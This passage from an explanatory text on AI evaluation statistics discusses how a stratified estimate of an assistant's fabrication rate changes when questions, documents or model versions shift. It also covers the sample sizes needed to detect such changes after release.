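A fabrication rate belongs to its target population, and each part of that population can change. In the stratified example, the search step found nothing useful for 5 percent of questions. If employees start asking about a new benefit that the documents don't cover, that share might rise to 20 percent. The overall rate would then be:

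0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0020

The rate has risen fourfold, to 0.2 percent, although nobody has changed the software. If only the mix of questions has changed, the tester can update the estimate by weighting each group's old rate by its new share of the questions. This is a strong reason to publish the rate for each group. But the method doesn't help with questions unlike any in the test, or with users who have learned to phrase their questions differently.

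New documents can change the failure rates within the groups. Adding a long, badly scanned contract may cause errors in answers that used to be safe. A new model version can change all the rates at once, along with the weak spots that an importance sampler has learned to target. The old sampler would then concentrate on the wrong inputs, and its estimate could be far too low. Wu and Hilton give this kind of shift as a main reason to study rare failures, since an input that almost never occurred in testing may become common later. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such changes, but they suggest continuing to measure the riskiest questions after release so that the forecast reflects actual use.

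Detecting a change in a low rate requires reading many answers. If the assistant's overall rate doubled from 0.051 percent, a tester would need a random sample of about 18,000 answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, even if the old rate were known exactly. If the rate in the small group doubled from 1 to 2 percent, about 900 answers from that group would be enough.

A vendor that checked only the weak spots after each update would miss new problems elsewhere. If an update raised the rate in the large group from 0.001 to 0.1 percent, the overall rate would almost triple. A random sample of 3,000 answers from that group would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of the new fabrications.
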